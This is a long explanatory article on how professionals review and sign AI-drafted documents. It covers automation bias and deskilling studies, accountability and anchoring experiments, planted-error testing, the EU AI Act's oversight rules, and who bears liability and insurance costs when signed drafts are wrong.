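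Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour. They were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. This is less surprising than it seems, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three anyway.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably handles part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. This is harmful only if they can no longer manage when the tool fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating. They add that if AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that use those doctors as the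 comparison group may exaggerate AI's benefit.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

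| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The experienced doctors gained nothing from it, possibly because some of them disliked it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the system's sound signal disturbing. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, although a few inexperienced doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

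The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Someone who will have the AI back tomorrow may search a little less carefully today, even when the AI isn't marking the screen. Such complacency could fade once the AI was gone for good, but it would still matter for signers, who will usually keep using AI.

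The worry about trainees is that they may never acquire the skill, but the little evidence from colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and found that those trained with AI later did better. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Also, marking a growth on a screen may teach a beginner where to look in a way that providing a finished report does not.

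In colonoscopy, researchers can count what doctors find without help. Law firms and engineering offices normally keep no such count, so their signers could get worse at checking drafts for years before anyone noticed.

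## What makes reviewers check more carefully

Reviewers tend to check more when they know in advance that someone will ask about their accuracy or their method. Merely telling them that they are responsible seems to do little. These results come from tests with automated aids that psychologists have run since the 1990s. They support only part of the assumption behind professional discipline, which is that people who must answer for their work take more care over it.

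### Accountability experiments

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran another simulated cockpit study, in which they told some students they would be held accountable for how they did. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with the automated aid. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that they also verified the aid's recommendations more. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. A clinic that audits how quickly its doctors close their notes, for example, holds them accountable for speed.

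Working professionals responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights for *Automation bias*. Imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did double-check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues that supported their actions. This is a problem for any profession that relies on attestations, because a signer can sincerely attest to a check that never happened.

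In a hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with help from a dashboard that rated the candidates. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings. One group received basic instructions. Another also read that such systems make errors and should be checked. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

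| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

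The third group reported feeling more responsible but did not check significantly more than people with basic instructions. The warning was more effective at increasing checking, but it did not improve people's choices, perhaps because the task was easy and most people got four out of five right anyway. The warned group still rated their decisions higher than the group with basic instructions did, so a warning may make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

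Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so an extra reminder adds little. If so, the same should apply to lawyers and doctors, who have known since their training that they answer for what they sign. Adding "you are responsible for this document" above the signature line would then do little to make them check more carefully.

Accountability may matter more when the tool is visibly poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Few offices would buy a drafting tool that was wrong 40% of the time, so the study only weakly supports relying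 on accountability when the tool is good.

### Justifying the method or the result

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and found that accountability can improve judgment, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience that:

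- has views they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- wants to know how they reached the decision, and not only whether it turned out well;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The way people prepare to be questioned helps explain these conditions. Someone who knows what the boss thinks can save effort by agreeing. If they don't know, they have to anticipate several objections by looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Someone who has already committed to an answer has an incentive to defend it instead. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people must not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

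Courts and disciplinary boards usually question signers after they have signed, when the pressure to defend the work is strongest. Sethi's motion in *LNU*, which called invented cases typographical errors, is what one would expect from a signer who starts explaining his work only after signing it. Questions asked before filing would do more for accuracy. For every brief, a supervising partner could ask the associate which authorities she read and which one worried her most.

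Judging people's methods is preferred because people judged only on results may become anxious, stick to a failing course or avoid risks, and they get no guidance about what to do differently. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysts, adds that people can manipulate results. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings growth, changed the timing of shipments to produce that growth.

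But checks on method can become a formality. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that analysts will spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour instead of studying the world. Similarly, a signer who has to complete a form listing 40 verified citations could tick every box without checking the citations.

In the best experiment comparing the two approaches, forecasters judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on whether their method followed good practice, and the gap grew over time. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters judged on method, however, wrote explanations that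 helped other people forecast better. Those judged on both were more accurate than those judged on method alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

Unlike most signers, the forecasters could learn from their results, because every question eventually had an answer. An engineer may never find out that a foundation was too weak, and a doctor seldom hears about an error in a note that nobody acted on. So it seems sensible to judge signers on results where errors come to light quickly, as with citations in a contested case, and mainly on method where they do not.

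Even a clear-headed reviewer may have too little reason to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that overreliance on AI advice stems partly from misaligned incentives, which neither training nor better explanations would fix. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a citation takes five minutes to check, so each check costs $25. If one citation in 50 is false, one false citation in ten is discovered, and the fine is $2,500, skipping a check costs the lawyer $2,500 × 1/50 × 1/10 = $5 on average. The fine would have to be $12,500 for skipping a check to cost as much as doing it. If the tool improved so that only one citation in 500 was false, the fine would have to be $125,000.

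Most lawyers also care about their clients and their reputations, which the calculation omits. But it does show why reducing the effort of checking, or making skipped checks more visible, may be easier than continuing to raise the penalty.

### Signing at the top of the form

One proposed method, which would cost almost nothing, was to have people sign a declaration of truthfulness before filling in a form instead of after. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people were more honest when they signed first. They suggested that signing first would remind people of their ethics before they had a chance to cheat.

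The paper included two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, in which people reported their earnings and expenses on a mock tax form. Fewer cheated when the signature came first. It also included a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 26,100 miles since their last report, compared with 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, so the higher figure seemed to reflect more honest reporting. Governments began to redesign forms accordingly.

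Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tried to build on the finding and could not reproduce it. The team included all five researchers who first reported it. Across six studies with 5,794 participants, moving the signature made no detectable difference to dishonesty. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect a seventh the size of the original.

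They also noticed that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the experiment began. The average odometer reading was about 75,000 miles in one group and 59,700 in the other, though random assignment of so many customers should have made the averages nearly equal. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada reported strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal's retraction is dated 13 September 2021, according to Mazar's note on the paper in *Living #100* (2023).

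So there is no good evidence that a court or hospital would gain anything by moving its attestation to the top of the page. The replication compared two positions for a signature, and it doesn't show whether signing is better than not signing. Some other experiments have found that people cheat less after pledging to be honest, but all of this research is about lying for money. A doctor who signs an unread note is usually being careless, and a reminder to be honest doesn't tell her which sentence to check.

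### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may treat it as a starting point and adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. The obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A doctor could write down the likely diagnosis before opening the draft, and an engineer could estimate a beam's size before running the tool.

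In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed three cases and got the last one wrong. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

The participants who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and chose whether to confirm or change their own. Only 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Many seem to have settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had a similar result. When they could see the AI's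 assessments, about 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases the AI got wrong.

Committing to an answer first therefore led people to a good judgment, but many then abandoned it. Agudo and colleagues suggest sending any disagreement between the person and the AI to a third party for a final decision. This would work only if the office kept the reviewer's first answer, because the final version alone would not show the disagreement.

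Whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own matters less when the AI is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, though clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial contained no planted errors, so it is better evidence of how clinicians use good advice than of how they catch bad advice. Even so, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after clinicians consulted the AI.

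The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion may not be independent. When the clinician went first and pasted in her answer, the AI's list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, even though it had been told to ignore her answer. When the AI went first, the two lists matched completely in only 3%. The model seems to have anchored on the clinician's answer. An office that wants two independent opinions should have the AI finish its analysis without seeing the reviewer's, then show both together.

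Reviewers take a little longer when they form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Clinicians in Everett's trial averaged 688 seconds a case when they did this and 631 when they saw the AI's judgment first. The gap rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. Long drafts would require much more extra time, because forming an independent view of a whole brief is most of the work of writing one. Before reading the draft, a lawyer could still write down the three or four points that the brief has to prove.

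Reviewers who regularly use an AI tool may be influenced by it even when they record their own judgment before seeing its output. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI system, and they kept making the system's errors when they later did the task alone. A doctor who has used the same tool for a year might likewise make its usual mistakes even if she writes down her diagnosis first.

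### Prompts that force reflection

One way to make reviewers check more carefully is to interrupt them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with people who had to find a lower-carbohydrate substitute for a meal. Some had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when the AI simply added explanations, though they still followed some.

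Participants most disliked the designs that worked best. These designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to people who don't, though the second group may need the most help. A hospital that introduces an unpopular prompt can expect its staff to find ways around it.

Reviewers also seem to need more than a reminder to check. In another experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, the screen reminded some participants to verify the automated aid's directions, while others received training about automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues report that the trained participants did better than those who were only reminded. Training reduced the number of wrong directions people followed but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. This partial benefit is consistent with the trial in Pakistan, where AI-trained physicians still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice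 was wrong.

A useful prompt would probably name a specific detail to check. A doctor can answer "Have you reviewed this note?" from habit, but to answer "Which allergy did the patient report?" she has to look, and the software can compare her answer with the draft. The question should change from day to day, or doctors will learn to check only the allergy.

### Confidence signals

If reviewers can't check everything, a signal could show them where to look. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of them false, and the reviewer has time to check 20. If she picks at random, she will find one false citation on average. If the software marks 20 citations as doubtful, including four of the false ones, she can find four by checking those.

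The fifth false citation now looks safer because the software has rated it as reliable. A signal therefore reduces errors overall but makes reviewers more likely to miss the errors it doesn't flag, just as the British radiologists overlooked cancers that their software had not marked. Checking a sample of the unflagged citations would help a little and would also show whether the signal is accurate.

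An overall accuracy figure is less useful, since it's the same for every sentence in a draft, but it may still discourage blind trust. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate. Only a minority changed their answers, but we can't tell how much the accuracy figure contributed, because participants had made their own predictions first.

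Signals about individual cases are more promising but have a mixed record. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues at IBM found that showing a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Knowing that a model is unsure helps only if the reviewer knows something the model does not. A radiologist can look at the image again, but the laypeople in IBM's experiment, who were asked to predict strangers' incomes, had no other information to check.

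In 2026 Qazi and colleagues followed up their Pakistani trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from a language model, and the advice was wrong in three. The nudge combined both kinds of signal, a cue about the model's general accuracy and a signal for each case. Combining them is a reasonable way to find something that works, but the trial can't show which one caused any effect.

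Separate scores for the three flawed cases and the three sound ones would measure such a nudge better than an average across all six. Good signals should raise scores on the flawed cases and leave scores on the sound ones unchanged. A nudge that merely made doctors suspicious could raise scores on the flawed cases but lower them on the sound ones. A hospital would also need signals that work on cases where nobody has planted errors and the software has to find the doubtful advice itself.

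### A second reader

A second reader catches more errors if they check the draft independently, but independence is hard to achieve. If each reader independently catches 70% of errors, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, compared with 30% for one reader. If the second reader skims because a colleague has already read the draft, and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the two miss 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, only slightly better than one reader.

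In Skitka's cockpit experiments, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong directions from an automated aid. Both crew members saw the aid at the same time, so they may have made the same mistake or relied on each other to check. The five lawyers who signed the Kansas patent filings were in a similar position.

A second reader is more useful with a separate task. One person could look up each cited case to check that it exists and supports the point, while the other reads the argument. Or both could read the whole draft without seeing each other's comments, as readers do in breast-screening programmes that use independent double reading. Either way, someone has to decide what happens when the readers disagree.

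Because second readings take up reviewers' time, it makes sense to concentrate them where errors are most likely. The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence that this can work. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and, on higher-risk images, the software's marks. With this approach, radiologists found more cancers and did much less reading than when two of them read every mammogram.

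The trial changed both the number of readers and what they could see, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also removed readers from the examinations that the software rated safe, which is where any cancers it missed would be. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not increase, but if it had, this would have been a serious objection.

Law firms and clinics don't yet have a risk score for drafts that is supported by comparable evidence. They could instead use simple rules, such as requiring two readings for doses, allergies, quotations and any authority the firm has never cited before, but only one for routine paragraphs.

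### Planted errors

Unlike these designs, planting errors lets an office estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss. Someone inserts known mistakes into a sample of drafts, sends them through normal review and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with X-ray machines that project fake weapons into images of real bags and immediately show screeners whether they noticed.

Planting errors also means that reviewers encounter errors more often. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people perform better later, when targets were rare. Kupfer and colleagues cite process control experiments in which people who had experienced a system's failures in training later relied on it less. They suggest deliberately programming errors into hiring software and pointing out any that people miss.

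A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. A firm should therefore be cautious about ranking individual lawyers by their scores, though it could combine everyone's results to see whether its review process works.

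The errors also have to resemble those the AI makes, including misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. The best source of realistic errors is probably the office's list of past mistakes.

The worst outcome would be for a planted error to be released. A judge is unlikely to accept a quality programme as an excuse for a fake citation, and a false allergy in a live record could hurt someone. Offices should plant errors in copies of drafts, or use software that removes them automatically before release. Reviewers also lose time on the copies, and some will resent the test. Telling them that tests happen, but not when, seems fairer and should encourage more careful reading throughout.

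A test of this kind meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Reviewers know before they start that someone will compare their work with the right answer, and they get the result soon enough to learn from it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law makes human oversight a design requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

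- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

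High-risk uses include sorting job applications and helping courts research and interpret facts and law. Many medical devices that contain AI also qualify. A law firm's drafting tool generally would not count as high-risk, and neither would an AI scribe that only writes up a consultation, unless the scribe counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Much of the work that professionals sign therefore falls outside Article 14.

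The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 has the same weakness as the FDA's test for decision software, since people who can oversee a system may not do so. RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, lets officials change its assessments. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials are careless, since the system may be right about most low-risk prisoners. But the option to override the system appears to change few assessments.

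The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias resembles the warning in Kupfer's experiment, which led to more checking but no better choices. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important, given how Skitka's crews performed. No comparable rule covers the other high-risk uses.

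### How many errors survive review

The value of a review depends on how many errors the drafts contain as well as how many the reviewer catches. If *p* is the share of drafts with an error and *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, the share of signed drafts that still contain an error is:

*p*(1 − *d*)

Suppose a tool makes an error in 5% of drafts and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Then 1% of signed drafts contain an error (5% × 0.2). Now suppose a better tool makes an error in 0.5% of drafts, but reviewers relax and catch only 30% of the errors. Then 0.35% of signed drafts contain an error (0.5% × 0.7).

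| Per 10,000 drafts | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 500 | 50 |
| Caught in review | 400 | 15 |
| Signed with the error | 100 | 35 |
| Chance that a given error gets through | 20% | 70% |

Clients and patients are better off with the better tool, even though each error is three and a half times as likely to get past the signer. They would be better off even if nobody reviewed its drafts, since its 50 errors are fewer than the 100 that get past the signer with the worse tool. Most of the safety with the better tool therefore comes from the software, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who thinks of the signature as the main safeguard.

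At ten minutes a draft, reviewers spend roughly four hours per error caught with the older tool and 111 hours with the better one. Spending 111 hours is probably worthwhile to prevent a collapsed floor, but not to correct a misspelt name. If reviewers kept catching 80% of errors with the better tool, only 10 would survive instead of 35, so the designs described above could still help.

The calculation treats *d* as fixed, but it depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a reviewer with less time reads only part of each draft and catches proportionally fewer. With the older tool's error rate of 5%, an eight-hour day would look like this:

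| Drafts signed in a day | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Signed drafts with an error | Bad drafts released a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 80% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 96 | 5 | 40% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 480 | 1 | 8% | 4.6% | 22 |

Real reviewers would probably do better than this at first, because some errors are obvious at a glance. But at 480 drafts a day, the reviewer removes fewer than one error in ten, while everyone who receives the signed draft assumes that a professional has checked it. Cigna's doctors worked far faster than that, averaging 1.2 seconds a claim.

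Ten minutes is plausible for difficult work, since the clinicians in Everett's trial took about ten and a half minutes per case when the AI went first. For simpler drafts, an auditor can start with the time needed just to read them. At 240 words a minute, reading 300 notes of 400 words each takes eight hours and twenty minutes, so a doctor who signed them all in an eight-hour day cannot have read every one.

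## Who bears the cost when a signed draft is wrong

Some errors get past even careful reviewers, and somebody then loses money, a court case or their health. The signer, the employer, the maker of the AI tool and their insurers may each pay for part of the loss, and the injured person bears the rest. Most of the rules that divide the loss are older than AI drafting. Scholars have also argued about who deserves the blame, and two of their worries are opposites.

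### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it can be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't meet the specification. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do that, and its manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in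 which nobody is responsible.

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers closing the gap by having an expert sign off on the machine's work. He rejects the idea because the software was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine came with one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." His objection is wrong for drafting, since a lawyer or doctor is there anyway and wants to save time on writing. But he has a point when checking a draft takes as long as writing it, because an office will then be tempted to keep the machine and drop the check.

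Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and walk away, and the parents are entitled to an explanation. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they took every reasonable precaution. When several people contribute to a harm, each must still answer for it. If an AI scribe drops an allergy from a medical note and the patient suffers, the doctor who signed the note, the clinic that chose the scribe and the engineers who built it would probably all owe the patient an explanation.

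Kiener's argument identifies who must explain, which is a large part of being answerable, but not who should pay. A patient with a dozen people to question may also struggle to get a useful answer from any of them.

Another reply, from Danaher in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, is that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because machines can relieve people of some of the burden of tragic choices, in which every option is bad. That argument might apply to deciding which patient gets the last intensive care bed. It is much less persuasive for an invented citation, which a lawyer could have looked up.

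Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that when an automated system fails, people will find someone to blame, often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system he or she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running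 despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and its designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

Elish acknowledges that operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed its maker rather than the technicians. This may be partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known. Elish writes about how the public perceives blame and leaves legal liability aside.

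Professionals who sign AI drafts usually have more control than the reactor operators did, because they have time to investigate and can refuse to sign. A lawyer with two weeks to check a brief has that control, but a doctor whose employer expects her to sign 300 notes a day has little time to check each one and is much closer to being a crumple zone.

Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same accident, since he asks who deserves blame and she asks who gets it. When nobody clearly deserves it, the person whose name is on the document is easy to blame.

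### What the signer and the employer pay

Suppose a scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note and a doctor employed by a hospital signs it. Another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction that costs her $200,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

To win a negligence claim against the doctor who signed the draft, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Breach is likely to be the hardest to prove. The test is whether the doctor did what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, each side hires experts to testify about this, and a jury usually decides between them. In Germany, judges generally rely on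 a court-appointed expert.

Neither system has a settled rule on how closely a doctor must read a scribe's note. If most doctors skim, the hospital's lawyers will argue that skimming is normal practice. Courts have become less willing to treat normal practice as conclusive, so a jury could still find skimming careless. But a doctor who read the note properly and missed the omission may not have been negligent, in which case the patient gets nothing from her, even though she signed the note.

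A client who sues a lawyer over a bad brief generally also has to prove that a good one would have won the case. The family in *LNU v. Blanche* won their appeal despite the invented citations in their brief, so they would struggle to show any loss from it.

If the doctor was negligent, the hospital usually has to pay as well, because employers are liable for employees' negligence at work even when the employer did nothing wrong. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by buying the scribe without testing it or by leaving doctors no time to check notes. Law firms are in a similar position. This partly answers Elish's worry, since the money comes from the organisation that set the workload. The damage to the signer's reputation is harder to shift to the employer. In the United States, anyone who pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report it to a federal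 database that hospitals consult before hiring.

### What the maker of the tool pays

The hospital could try to recover the $200,000 from the company that sold it the scribe, but the contract will probably limit how much it can get. Software contracts commonly disclaim accuracy, require the customer to review the output, and cap damages at about a year's fees. OpenAI's terms for individual users have capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. A hospital that paid $30,000 a year under a typical cap would recover at most about $30,000. The vendor can also cite the duty to review and the doctor's signature to argue that catching the error was her job.

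The patient never agreed to the contract, so she can sue the vendor directly. Under product liability law, manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, though this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. Still, the maker of an AI scribe could argue that it sold a tool for professionals and adequately warned them to check the notes.

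Patients in the European Union will soon have a stronger claim against the makers of AI systems. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

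Under the directive, a maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, or pay that person less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A doctor's failure to catch the missing allergy would therefore not reduce what the vendor owed the patient, though the vendor might then try to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital. The directive moves the law towards sharing responsibility with the manufacturer, which 41% of European radiologists favoured in a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*. Another 41% expected to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's errors themselves.

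However, it covers only some of the work that professionals sign. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses. The patient could therefore use it, but a client who lost a lawsuit because of an invented citation could not. It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December.

A vendor could also argue that the defect was in the text, not the software. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. The patient would reply that a person wrote that column, whereas a scribe that omits allergies is malfunctioning. The patient's argument seems stronger, but the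 courts have not yet decided the question.

### What insurers refuse to cover

Doctors, lawyers and engineers buy professional liability insurance against claims of negligence. Traditional policies don't mention AI, so they generally cover a negligent signer whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. Some insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Those policies mostly leave professional mistakes to separate cover, so the clauses should have a limited effect on signers. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that extends to professional liability and rules out claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. A law firm with that clause could be covered if an associate invented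 a citation but not if a chatbot did.

Insurers reasonably worry that a flaw in a popular model could produce the same error in thousands of offices at once, leaving them to pay all the claims together, whereas a careless associate damages only one firm's work. Other insurers see a market in this risk. In 2025 Armilla, an AI insurance start-up, began selling cover for losses from underperforming AI tools, with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

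A broad exclusion also discourages professionals from keeping the records of AI use that courts and engineering boards want, because an insurer could use those records to refuse a claim. It would be better to cover AI-assisted work on condition that the office reviews it properly, which would give the office a financial reason to check.

Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. If a lawyer has none, the injured person may get nothing even after winning in court, particularly if the lawyer practises alone.

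### Radiologists who disagree with AI

Few lawsuits over AI-assisted diagnosis have reached a jury, so researchers have used mock jurors to study how people might assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 participants. Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if AI had detected it than if the radiologist had worked without AI.

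Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed on a CT scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

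The experiment can't show whether participants valued the independent first opinion or just the extra reading. A third version, with two readings after the AI's result, would help tell these explanations apart. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

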